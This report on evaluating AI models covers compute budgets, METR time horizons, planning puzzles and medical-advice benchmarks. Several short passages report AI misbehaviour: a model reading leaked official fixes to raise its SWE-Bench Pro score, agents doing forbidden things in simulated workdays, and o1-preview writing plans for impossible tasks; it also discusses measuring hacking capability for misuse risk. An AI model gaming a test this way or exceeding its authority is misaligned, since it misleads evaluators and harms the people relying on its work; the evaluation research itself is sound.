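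McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if, at the end of the tested range, it was gaining less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, which are small hacking exercises, were still improving at the limit of 50 million. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only with budgets between 10 and 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six curves had flattened within 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six flattened between the usual budget and the new limit. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

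The second hacking benchmark, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had earlier found no plateau in performance on such attacks as the token budget grew. In the newer data, three of five models were still improving at the budget limit. The oldest model had stopped improving, probably because it couldn't get any further, and the newest had stopped improving after completing most of the steps.

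AISI attributes these differences to extra compute helping most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. A model can't test a reply to a patient in this way. HealthBench is the closest of the seven to giving advice, so its flat curve suggests that a larger budget alone won't improve advice much. But this is one benchmark with one scaffold, and a weakness in the grading or the scaffold could have hidden an improvement.

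### Why a fixed budget misjudges newer models

The study also found that a fixed budget can understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. On all six benchmarks with enough tasks to analyse, newer models solved tasks that older models could not. On five, they also solved a larger share of their solvable tasks on repeated attempts, but they used fewer tokens per solution on only four.

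The claim about understatement depends on how steeply a model's curve rises once it starts solving tasks. Newer models had steeper curves on capture-the-flag tasks (a rank correlation of 0.94 with release date), TerminalBench (0.60) and FrontierMath (0.60). The correlation was weak on SWE-Bench Pro (0.20) and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The finding is well supported for hacking and plausible for mathematics and command-line work, where it rests on six models. The budget also affects forecasts. AISI estimates that raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of hacking tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14, and makes the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

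A larger budget can't reveal much once a model has solved the whole test. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its capture-the-flag suite with only 2.5 million tokens. Evaluators of such models need harder tasks as well as more compute.

### Feedback and scaffolds

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance. Letting the model resubmit is an easy way to do this. In the AISI study, resubmission raised scores by 6.4 points (FrontierMath) to 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback made a smaller difference on SWE-Bench Pro and had no statistically clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

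A programmer can supply such feedback by running the tests, but the treasurer has no equivalent check because nobody knows in advance whether the loan will turn out to be a mistake. McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the trajectories that had received no feedback, counting only the first or last submission, as a user might receive it. Scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

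A fixed budget can also be split across several attempts. When ten short trajectories replaced one long one, the average share of tasks solved at least once rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, where an above-median score counted as a pass. The gain on the other three benchmarks was 3 to 6 points. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are among the newest models, all solved more of FrontierMath in one long trajectory. A user gets the large gain on HealthBench only if they can tell which of the ten replies is best.

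The best scaffold can also change with the budget. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports. The model either answered directly or used a more elaborate scaffold, in which it first planned its search and a program then checked the arithmetic and sources of each draft. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, direct answering scored 18% and the elaborate scaffold 0.1%, because planning used up the budget before the model could answer. At 1,500 tokens, the elaborate scaffold scored 24% and direct answering 20.6%. At 42,000 tokens, the scores were about 44% and 40%. An evaluator who tested only at 1,000 tokens would have rejected the scaffold that scored higher at both larger budgets.

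AISI used one simple scaffold throughout, so its scores are a lower limit on what a more determined evaluator or attacker could get from the same models.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

AISI's curves can only rise or stay level, because a trajectory counts as a success once any of its submissions is right. The curves therefore can't show whether further work makes a good answer worse, and other experiments suggest that it sometimes does.

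*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks built to make models less accurate as they reason longer. For example, a model might read that you have an apple and an orange, followed by several irrelevant statements about probability, and have to answer how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. When the researchers sorted DeepSeek R1's answers to the same questions by length, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest to 30% for the longest. The R1 result is weaker evidence, since a model may reason for longer because it has already made a mistake, and R1 showed no such drop when the researchers controlled the length themselves. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks.

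On ordinary tests the losses are smaller. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 41.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions with 2,000 tokens, 55.6% with 10,000 and 53.1% with 16,000. Going from 10,000 tokens to 16,000 lowered the score by 2.5 points, much less than the drop of about 14 points from limiting the model to 2,000.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, interrupted the reasoning of six open models at many points and had them answer from each. Accuracy after the full reasoning was on average 9.03 points lower than at the best earlier stopping point. Users could not gain the full 9 points by stopping early, because the researchers chose the best point for each trajectory after seeing the results, and the highest of many noisy measurements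 is partly luck.

More reasoning has similarly mixed effects on agents. Developers now offer an effort setting that controls how much a model reasons. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, which usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on TerminalBench, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Each task was run only once per setting, and in a check with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The net loss of three tasks therefore doesn't prove that the higher setting harms performance, but it gives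 a buyer little reason to pay for it.

Higher effort can also raise a score for the wrong reason. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks came with a project history that contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An evaluator who raises the budget should read some trajectories, since a model with more time has more chances to find a shortcut.

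In the simulated workdays, agents run at higher effort, with more compute, failed to do something required 30% less often, but they overstepped their authority by doing something forbidden only 10% less often.

### Choosing a budget and reporting the result

The right computing budget depends on which users the test is meant to represent. An evaluator worried about misuse needs to know the most a capable attacker could get out of the model, while one deciding whether to approve a model as an adviser needs to know what an ordinary user will typically get.

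| Setting | Well-funded misuser | Ordinary deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Raise the limit until the curve flattens | The limit and effort setting of the product |
| Attempts | Many, with any success counting | One, repeated only to measure reliability |
| Feedback | Yes, if the attacker could see whether an attempt worked | Only what the user or the software can really supply |
| Scaffold | The best the evaluator can build | The one the product uses |
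| Main score | Share of tasks solved at least once | Share solved on a single run, and share solved every time |

Someone misusing a model doesn't have to be very well funded. AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Fifty of them would cost about $500 and give the 92% chance calculated above for a task with a true success rate of 5%. Misuse tests should still include low budgets, because they show what somebody with very little money could do.

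If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report the result as a minimum, such as "at least 30%". Irregular proposes another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% succeed, the cost per success is $200. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that this figure first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts get far enough to succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go into attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for routine testing, but it may be too small for finding a model's limits, since the rarest successes can require more.

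For ordinary use, Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only if the result fails a check. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 88.6% of the time with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and the cost was 17.4% lower. But the method gives the model a second attempt, and it needs a reliable check, which the treasurer doesn't have.

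A useful report plots success against tokens, with each step along the horizontal axis standing for a tenfold increase, and shows the spread between repeated runs. It should also say:

- whether the token count includes the text the model reads
- how many attempts and submissions the model had, and with what feedback
- whether the score takes the first, last or best answer
- what a run cost on average and at most

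The cost of running a model in a product should also include the time users spend waiting. When Sun and colleagues valued that time at the average American wage, it made up over 80% of the full cost of running GPT-5.6-terra, a related model, at every setting they compared.

Evaluators often don't report the computing budget behind a score. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores on the benchmarks they used. Of these, 69% omitted the token limit, 56% omitted the number of attempts the model had at each task, and 46% omitted the number of answers it could submit. When two models' scores from such sources differ, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or their budgets.

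## Measuring how well a model plans and completes long tasks

After fixing the computing budget, an evaluator needs to find out how much work the model can complete before something goes wrong. The charity's six-month recovery plan might have twenty steps, and one bad step in the middle can make the whole plan fail. Researchers have measured this ability with puzzles whose solutions a program can check and, more recently, with real tasks sorted by how long they take a person.

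### Puzzles with checkable solutions

The planning problems on which o1-preview did much better than text generators come from PlanBench, a test set that Valmeekam and colleagues began in 2022. Most of them are set in Blocksworld, where a robot hand must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. The model writes out its moves, and a program simulates them to check whether each is legal and whether they reach the goal, so no one has to judge the plan. A version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic but replaces the words with unrelated ones, so that picking up a block might become "attack".

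In September 2024, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The best text generator solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and no text generator reached 5% on the disguised ones. But on ordinary problems that needed 20 to 40 moves, o1-preview's score fell to 23.6%. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it problems with no solution, it recognised this 27% of the time, and 54% of the time it wrote a complete plan that could not work. These scores are for a two-year-old model, so they are little evidence of what current models can do. It is still worth testing whether models write plans for impossible tasks, because a treasurer who asks how to repay a loan by June needs to know if it can't be done.

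The best-known dispute about such puzzles began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles that they could make larger in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023. Reasoning models such as R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Just before that point, their reasoning traces became shorter, though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped.

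Within days, Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that much of the collapse came from the test. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so models lost marks for failing to solve them. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, but models could write a short program that printed the moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen was right about the river crossings, since the models handled more than 100 pairs of travellers when given only solvable puzzles. But they still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 discs, too few for output limits to be the whole explanation, so Lawsen was only partly right about that puzzle.

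### How step errors compound

Simple arithmetic explains a good deal of what happened with the tower. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes *n* steps with probability *qⁿ*. At 99% per step, that is 82% for a 20-step plan and only 8% for the 255 moves of an eight-disc tower. A model that knew the procedure perfectly but slipped once in a hundred moves would therefore appear to collapse at about the size where these models did. (The shrinking traces are harder to explain this way.)

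The formula assumes that no mistake is ever repaired, which is a poor description of an agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. Suppose that the model makes a mistake on a share *e* of steps, and notices and repairs a share *r* of those mistakes before they do damage. The chance of finishing becomes

$$\bigl(1-e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With *e* at 1%, repairing nine mistakes in ten lets the model go about ten times as far at the same reliability:

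| Steps | No mistakes repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They had a small language model solve a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their software asked for one move at a time and put each to a vote among separate calls to the model, accepting a move only when it led by a set margin. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry out a plan. The method also relied on every move having one right answer that most calls would return.

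After that result, the Tower of Hanoi is of little use for testing the models of 2026. An agent that can run code doesn't even need the votes, because a program of about ten lines prints the moves for any number of discs. The distinction between *e* and *r* is still useful. Two agents with the same rate of slips can perform very differently over a long task if only one of them checks its work. An evaluator who reads trajectories can count slips and repairs separately. Some mistakes can't be repaired, however. If the charity's agent pays the wrong supplier on step 3, it may not get the money back even if it notices on step 4.

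### Task length as a measure of difficulty

Task length can be counted in steps for puzzles, but not for work such as fixing software. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead measures it by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

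The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the same tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These people are new to the problem, so a two-hour task would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, but someone who already knew the project might need much less. A task must also be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

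The model then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens, and people review the runs that look like reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

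where *p(t)* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Each doubling of task length lowers it by the same amount, β, and the 50% horizon is the length at which it reaches zero.

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was a 50% horizon of 870 minutes (14.5 hours) and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes. Those two points are enough to recover the curve. The odds at 80% are 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.39, and 870 minutes is 3.79 doublings of 63 minutes, so β is 1.39 / 3.79, or about 0.37. The rest follows:

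| Chance of success | Task length on the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 63 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 95% | 3.3 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds |

The model's actual results don't support the last row, which, taken literally, means that a model able to do nearly two days' work half the time can be trusted only with tasks that take a person nine seconds. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the test set, breaks the results down by task length. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take a person less than 4 minutes, and on 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. The fitted curve predicts only 80% to 89% for the second group. A curve drawn through 50% at 870 minutes and 94% at half an hour would put the 99% horizon at about 3.1 minutes, roughly 22 times the fitted curve's estimate. Both curves pass through the same 50%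 point, and there is too little data near 99% to choose between them.

METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. A model can't score 99% if 2% of the tasks are impossible. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator would need to see it complete about 300 independent tasks without a failure.

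A deployer can still learn something from these measurements. Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% divided the horizon by 14. The 50% horizon can also rise while the 80% horizon barely changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Someone choosing a model for unsupervised work would have gained little from that record. A sensible deployer would use the 80% horizon as a rough guide to how long tasks can be before problems start, then test the intended tasks directly.

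A model that succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon tends to succeed on every run of some tasks and fail on every run of others. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent and had the success rates on the fitted curve. Most failures at the horizon are therefore on tasks the model fails consistently, so running it again won't help much.

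This is also why the curve looks so unlike compounding error. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the chance of success would be

$$p(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

with *h* the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon would then be 280 minutes, and the model would almost never complete a task ten times longer than *h*. The fitted curve gives 63 minutes, and a 23% chance on the very long task. Real tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty, so some short ones defeat a model that gets through much longer ones.

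### How much weight the horizons can bear

METR's first data, released in March 2025, showed the horizon of the leading models doubling about every seven months from 2019. The estimate depends somewhat on the tasks used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

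METR's task set is weakest on long tasks. The revised set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier set, pointed out that so few tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models that one or two extra successes would noticeably raise the horizon. By early 2026 the best models were solving almost all the tasks. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting on 3 March, and two days later *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the specific number literally. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

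A month later it could set no upper limit. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tests alone couldn't show this, so METR also relied on the general trend and on information from Anthropic.

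Two statistical critiques from the autumn of 2026 concern how to interpret METR's time horizons. In one, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, question METR's use of a straight line, under which every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the models' results, then fitted a curve relating difficulty to human time without assuming its shape. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

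They checked their curve by predicting results on families of tasks that they had left out of the fitting, and it beat the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now old, so the correction makes little difference to recent ones. They don't dispute the exponential growth. Their more serious point is that the line might not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the tasks used to end. Another flat stretch there would make a modest improvement look like a large one.

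The other critique deals with the human times. METR treats each one as exact, though it may rest on a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that defeats many professionals is harder than the times of the successful ones suggest. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short for comparison with the rest, and this could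 change the doubling time as well.

The trend in time horizons is better established than any single model's time horizon. That suits forecasters, but someone deploying a model needs to know that model's horizon, and the estimate could well be off by a factor of two. Differences between the test tasks and the actual job could add further error.

### The November 2026 update and the judgement gap

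METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks than the old set, and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, a problem with long tasks that has grown along with the horizon.

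Results were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. In one, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another, they designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's staff rated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also states that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal repeats both statements. They are compatible if an evaluation could pass the bar without being useful to METR, but neither account explains what the bar was. Either way, the models had improved a good deal in a year, and people still did this work better.

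Mythos 5 showed signs of the same weakness in June, when METR gave it an open-ended research task. The model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult software tasks.

Part of the explanation is that training works best where a program can check the answer. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree. Slow feedback also makes it harder for a model to correct mistakes while it is working. An agent that debugs software gets an error message soon after most of its mistakes, so *r*, the share it repairs, can be high. If the charity's recovery plan relies on donations that never come, the treasurer may not find out until the fifth month, after taking every step that depended on them. A software horizon of a week is therefore no reason to trust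 a model with a week of financial planning. METR warns that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

A dispute over the size of the gap in practice began the day after the update. OpenAI had just reported that its models did worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated the gap using data from inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's account of Naam's figures, the 80% horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

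The direction of this finding is expected, but the multiples are less certain than they look. The horizons on the chart's side of the comparison are Naam's estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks. METR had not measured them, and any error in the conversion carries over to the multiples. Naam's article also addresses the objection that some of the tasks people set at work are impossible. If 15% of tasks can't be done by anyone, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, the horizon is 63 minutes at 80% success but under 5 minutes at 94%, so that share of impossible tasks would cut the 80% horizon by that much without any change in the model.

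That weakens the case that METR's chart overstates what the models can do. It is less reassuring to deployers, whose users will also send impossible requests. How the model responds to those requests is important to deployers, because a model that reports the obstacle is far safer than one that writes out a complete plan anyway, as o1-preview did in Blocksworld.

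## Testing the quality of advice in medicine and other high-stakes fields

An expert has to judge an answer when no program can check it, as with the charity's loan or a change to a patient's drugs. Experts disagree with each other, overlook what an answer leaves out and sometimes recognise a model's style. Medical researchers have the most practice in dealing with these problems, having tested diagnostic programs on written cases since Ledley and Lusted proposed doing so in 1959.

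### How experts mark an answer

Evaluators usually grade advice with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should include and avoid, with points for each item. Wu and colleagues built an unusually thorough one for their medical benchmark, whose 100 cases keep the gaps and distractions of the original records. For each case, physicians listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a five-day course of a particular antibiotic. The lists contained 4,249 actions in total, and a panel of 29 physicians, mostly specialists, gave each action three ratings for how far its benefits outweighed its harms.

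The list matters because more than 80% of the severe errors in the benchmark were omissions, and a rater looking only for mistakes in the reply would miss them.

An average score can hide the worst answers. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital records for patients with acute poisoning, average harm scores were low for DeepSeek, ChatGPT and physicians. But raters gave a high harm score to 8 of DeepSeek's 256 records, 5 of ChatGPT's and 2 of the physicians'. The study reports a p-value of 0.02 for this difference, but a chi-square test on those counts gives about 0.16, so the difference may well be due to chance. Evaluators should still report the number of severe cases.

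Two raters should mark at least some of the same answers, to show whether the rubric means the same thing to both. Simple agreement can flatter them. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater approves 90% of answers at random. They will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time without reading anything. If they actually agree on 87%, kappa is only 0.05 / 0.18, or 0.28.

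*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science*, compares OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. Two physicians who rated o1-preview's choices of the next diagnostic test agreed with each other on 87% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.26 because they approved of nearly all the choices. They agreed slightly less often (84%) on its lists of possible diagnoses, yet kappa was 0.66.

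Raters who know which answers came from a machine may mark them differently. In their experiment with emergency patients, Brodeur and colleagues therefore limited every list to five diagnoses, hid its source and asked the two raters to guess the source. The blinding worked for most of the lists, but not all. One rater answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and guessed correctly 15.2% of the time. The other couldn't tell in 94.4% of cases. If these percentages are of all the lists, the first rater guessed on only about one list in six, but about nine in ten of those guesses were right.

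*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested models on clinical guidelines with and without software that looked up the text. Blind rating failed because experts could recognise the answers that used the software. The researchers instead used measures that need no rater, such as the share of answers with a citation that leads to a real source, which rose from 0% without the software to between 51% and 89% with it. That share is a sound measure of whether a doctor can check the answer, but a much weaker measure of whether the advice was good.

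A model may also have read the case and its solution during training. Brodeur and colleagues used 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and compared those published before o1-preview's training data ended with those published after. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by the percentages, only 34 cases were in the later group, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memory. Using unpublished cases reduces this risk. Wu and colleagues kept part of their benchmark private, then trained two models on the public part to see how memorization would affect scores. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models being evaluated showed that pattern.

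Finally, interpreting a model's score requires a baseline. Researchers usually choose physicians, but software that hospitals already have may be harder to outperform, so a hospital that compares a model only with its own doctors could buy the weaker tool. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compares seven language models with Exomiser, an established program for diagnosing genetic diseases, on 5,213 published case reports. The best language model ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, while Exomiser did so in 35.5%.

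### What o1 could do, and what it did no better

Both o1-preview and o1 are reasoning models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the older models in the *Science* comparison, are text generators. Three of the experiments gave these results:

| Test | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a patient's care, median score | 5 | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases, median score | 6 | 97% | 92% | 74% |
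| Setting out the reasoning, share of perfect scores | 20 | 98% | 59% | 35% |

The management cases test decisions about what to do next for a patient, using scoring that 25 physicians had agreed on. After a statistical adjustment for differences between cases, o1-preview scored 41 points higher than GPT-4 and 48 points higher than physicians who answered the same cases. The low end of the uncertainty range for its lead over the physicians was 38 points.

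On the six landmark cases, o1-preview did not significantly beat any of its comparators. The cases come from a well-known 1990s study of diagnostic computers, and their owners have never released them, so the model can't have memorized them. Its estimated lead over GPT-4 was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from −19.0 to 27.7, which is too wide to show that the two models are equally good. The experiment had little chance of detecting a difference between them, because o1-preview answered each case only once and GPT-4's median was only 8 points below a perfect score.

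The third row needs careful interpretation because its scale measures how well a written answer documents clinical reasoning, which is close to what reasoning models routinely do. For the same cases, physicians also measured what share of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in each initial list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, senior physicians or trainees. Its answers therefore documented their reasoning far better but showed no clear gain in identifying the dangerous diagnoses. With 18 usable cases, the study could have missed a real improvement, but a buyer who saw only the reasoning scores would expect one.

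In a fifth experiment, the models estimated probabilities, such as the chance of heart disease before and after a test result. o1-preview was about as accurate as GPT-4, with a modest lead overall. Estimates from 553 clinicians varied far more than either model's.

The results suggest that o1-preview improved most over GPT-4 on tasks such as managing a patient's care, where a good answer has many parts that the model must work through. It improved less on tasks that depend on recognising a disease, which GPT-4 already did well, or on estimating a risk numerically. Reinforcement learning on multi-step problems would be expected to produce this pattern, but the pattern could also have other causes. The two models differ in more than their training to reason, and a rubric that gives points for each item favours a model that simply writes more.

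The sixth experiment used real, unedited records from 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. The figures are the share of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

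At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, when everyone had more information, it correctly diagnosed two more than the better physician. This is the best evidence in the article because it combines real records, blinded raters and physicians who worked on the same patients. But both physicians were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors. The experiment also scored only diagnosis, while much of the work in an emergency department is deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home.

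Elsewhere, the physicians' scores came from earlier studies, so other raters may have marked them under somewhat different conditions. The fifteen management answers aren't independent tests because they cover only five cases, and repeating those cases won't reveal whether they happen to suit the model. All the material was text, so the experiments didn't test whether a model would notice that a patient looked frightened or short of breath. The model also worked alone, so the results don't show how physicians would perform when using it. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, says the results hold up with real clinical data but don't show that deploying a model improves care. Rodman thinks the models are good at using information that a physician has already gathered, but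 poor at much of the gathering.

OpenAI has long since replaced both o1 models, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do.

### Early commitment to a diagnosis

In the same month, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reported a less flattering result in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models on 29 cases from a medical manual, asking questions in the order a doctor would face them: the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. But many failed over 80% of the time when asked for the possible diagnoses. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too soon, when a good clinician would keep several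 open.

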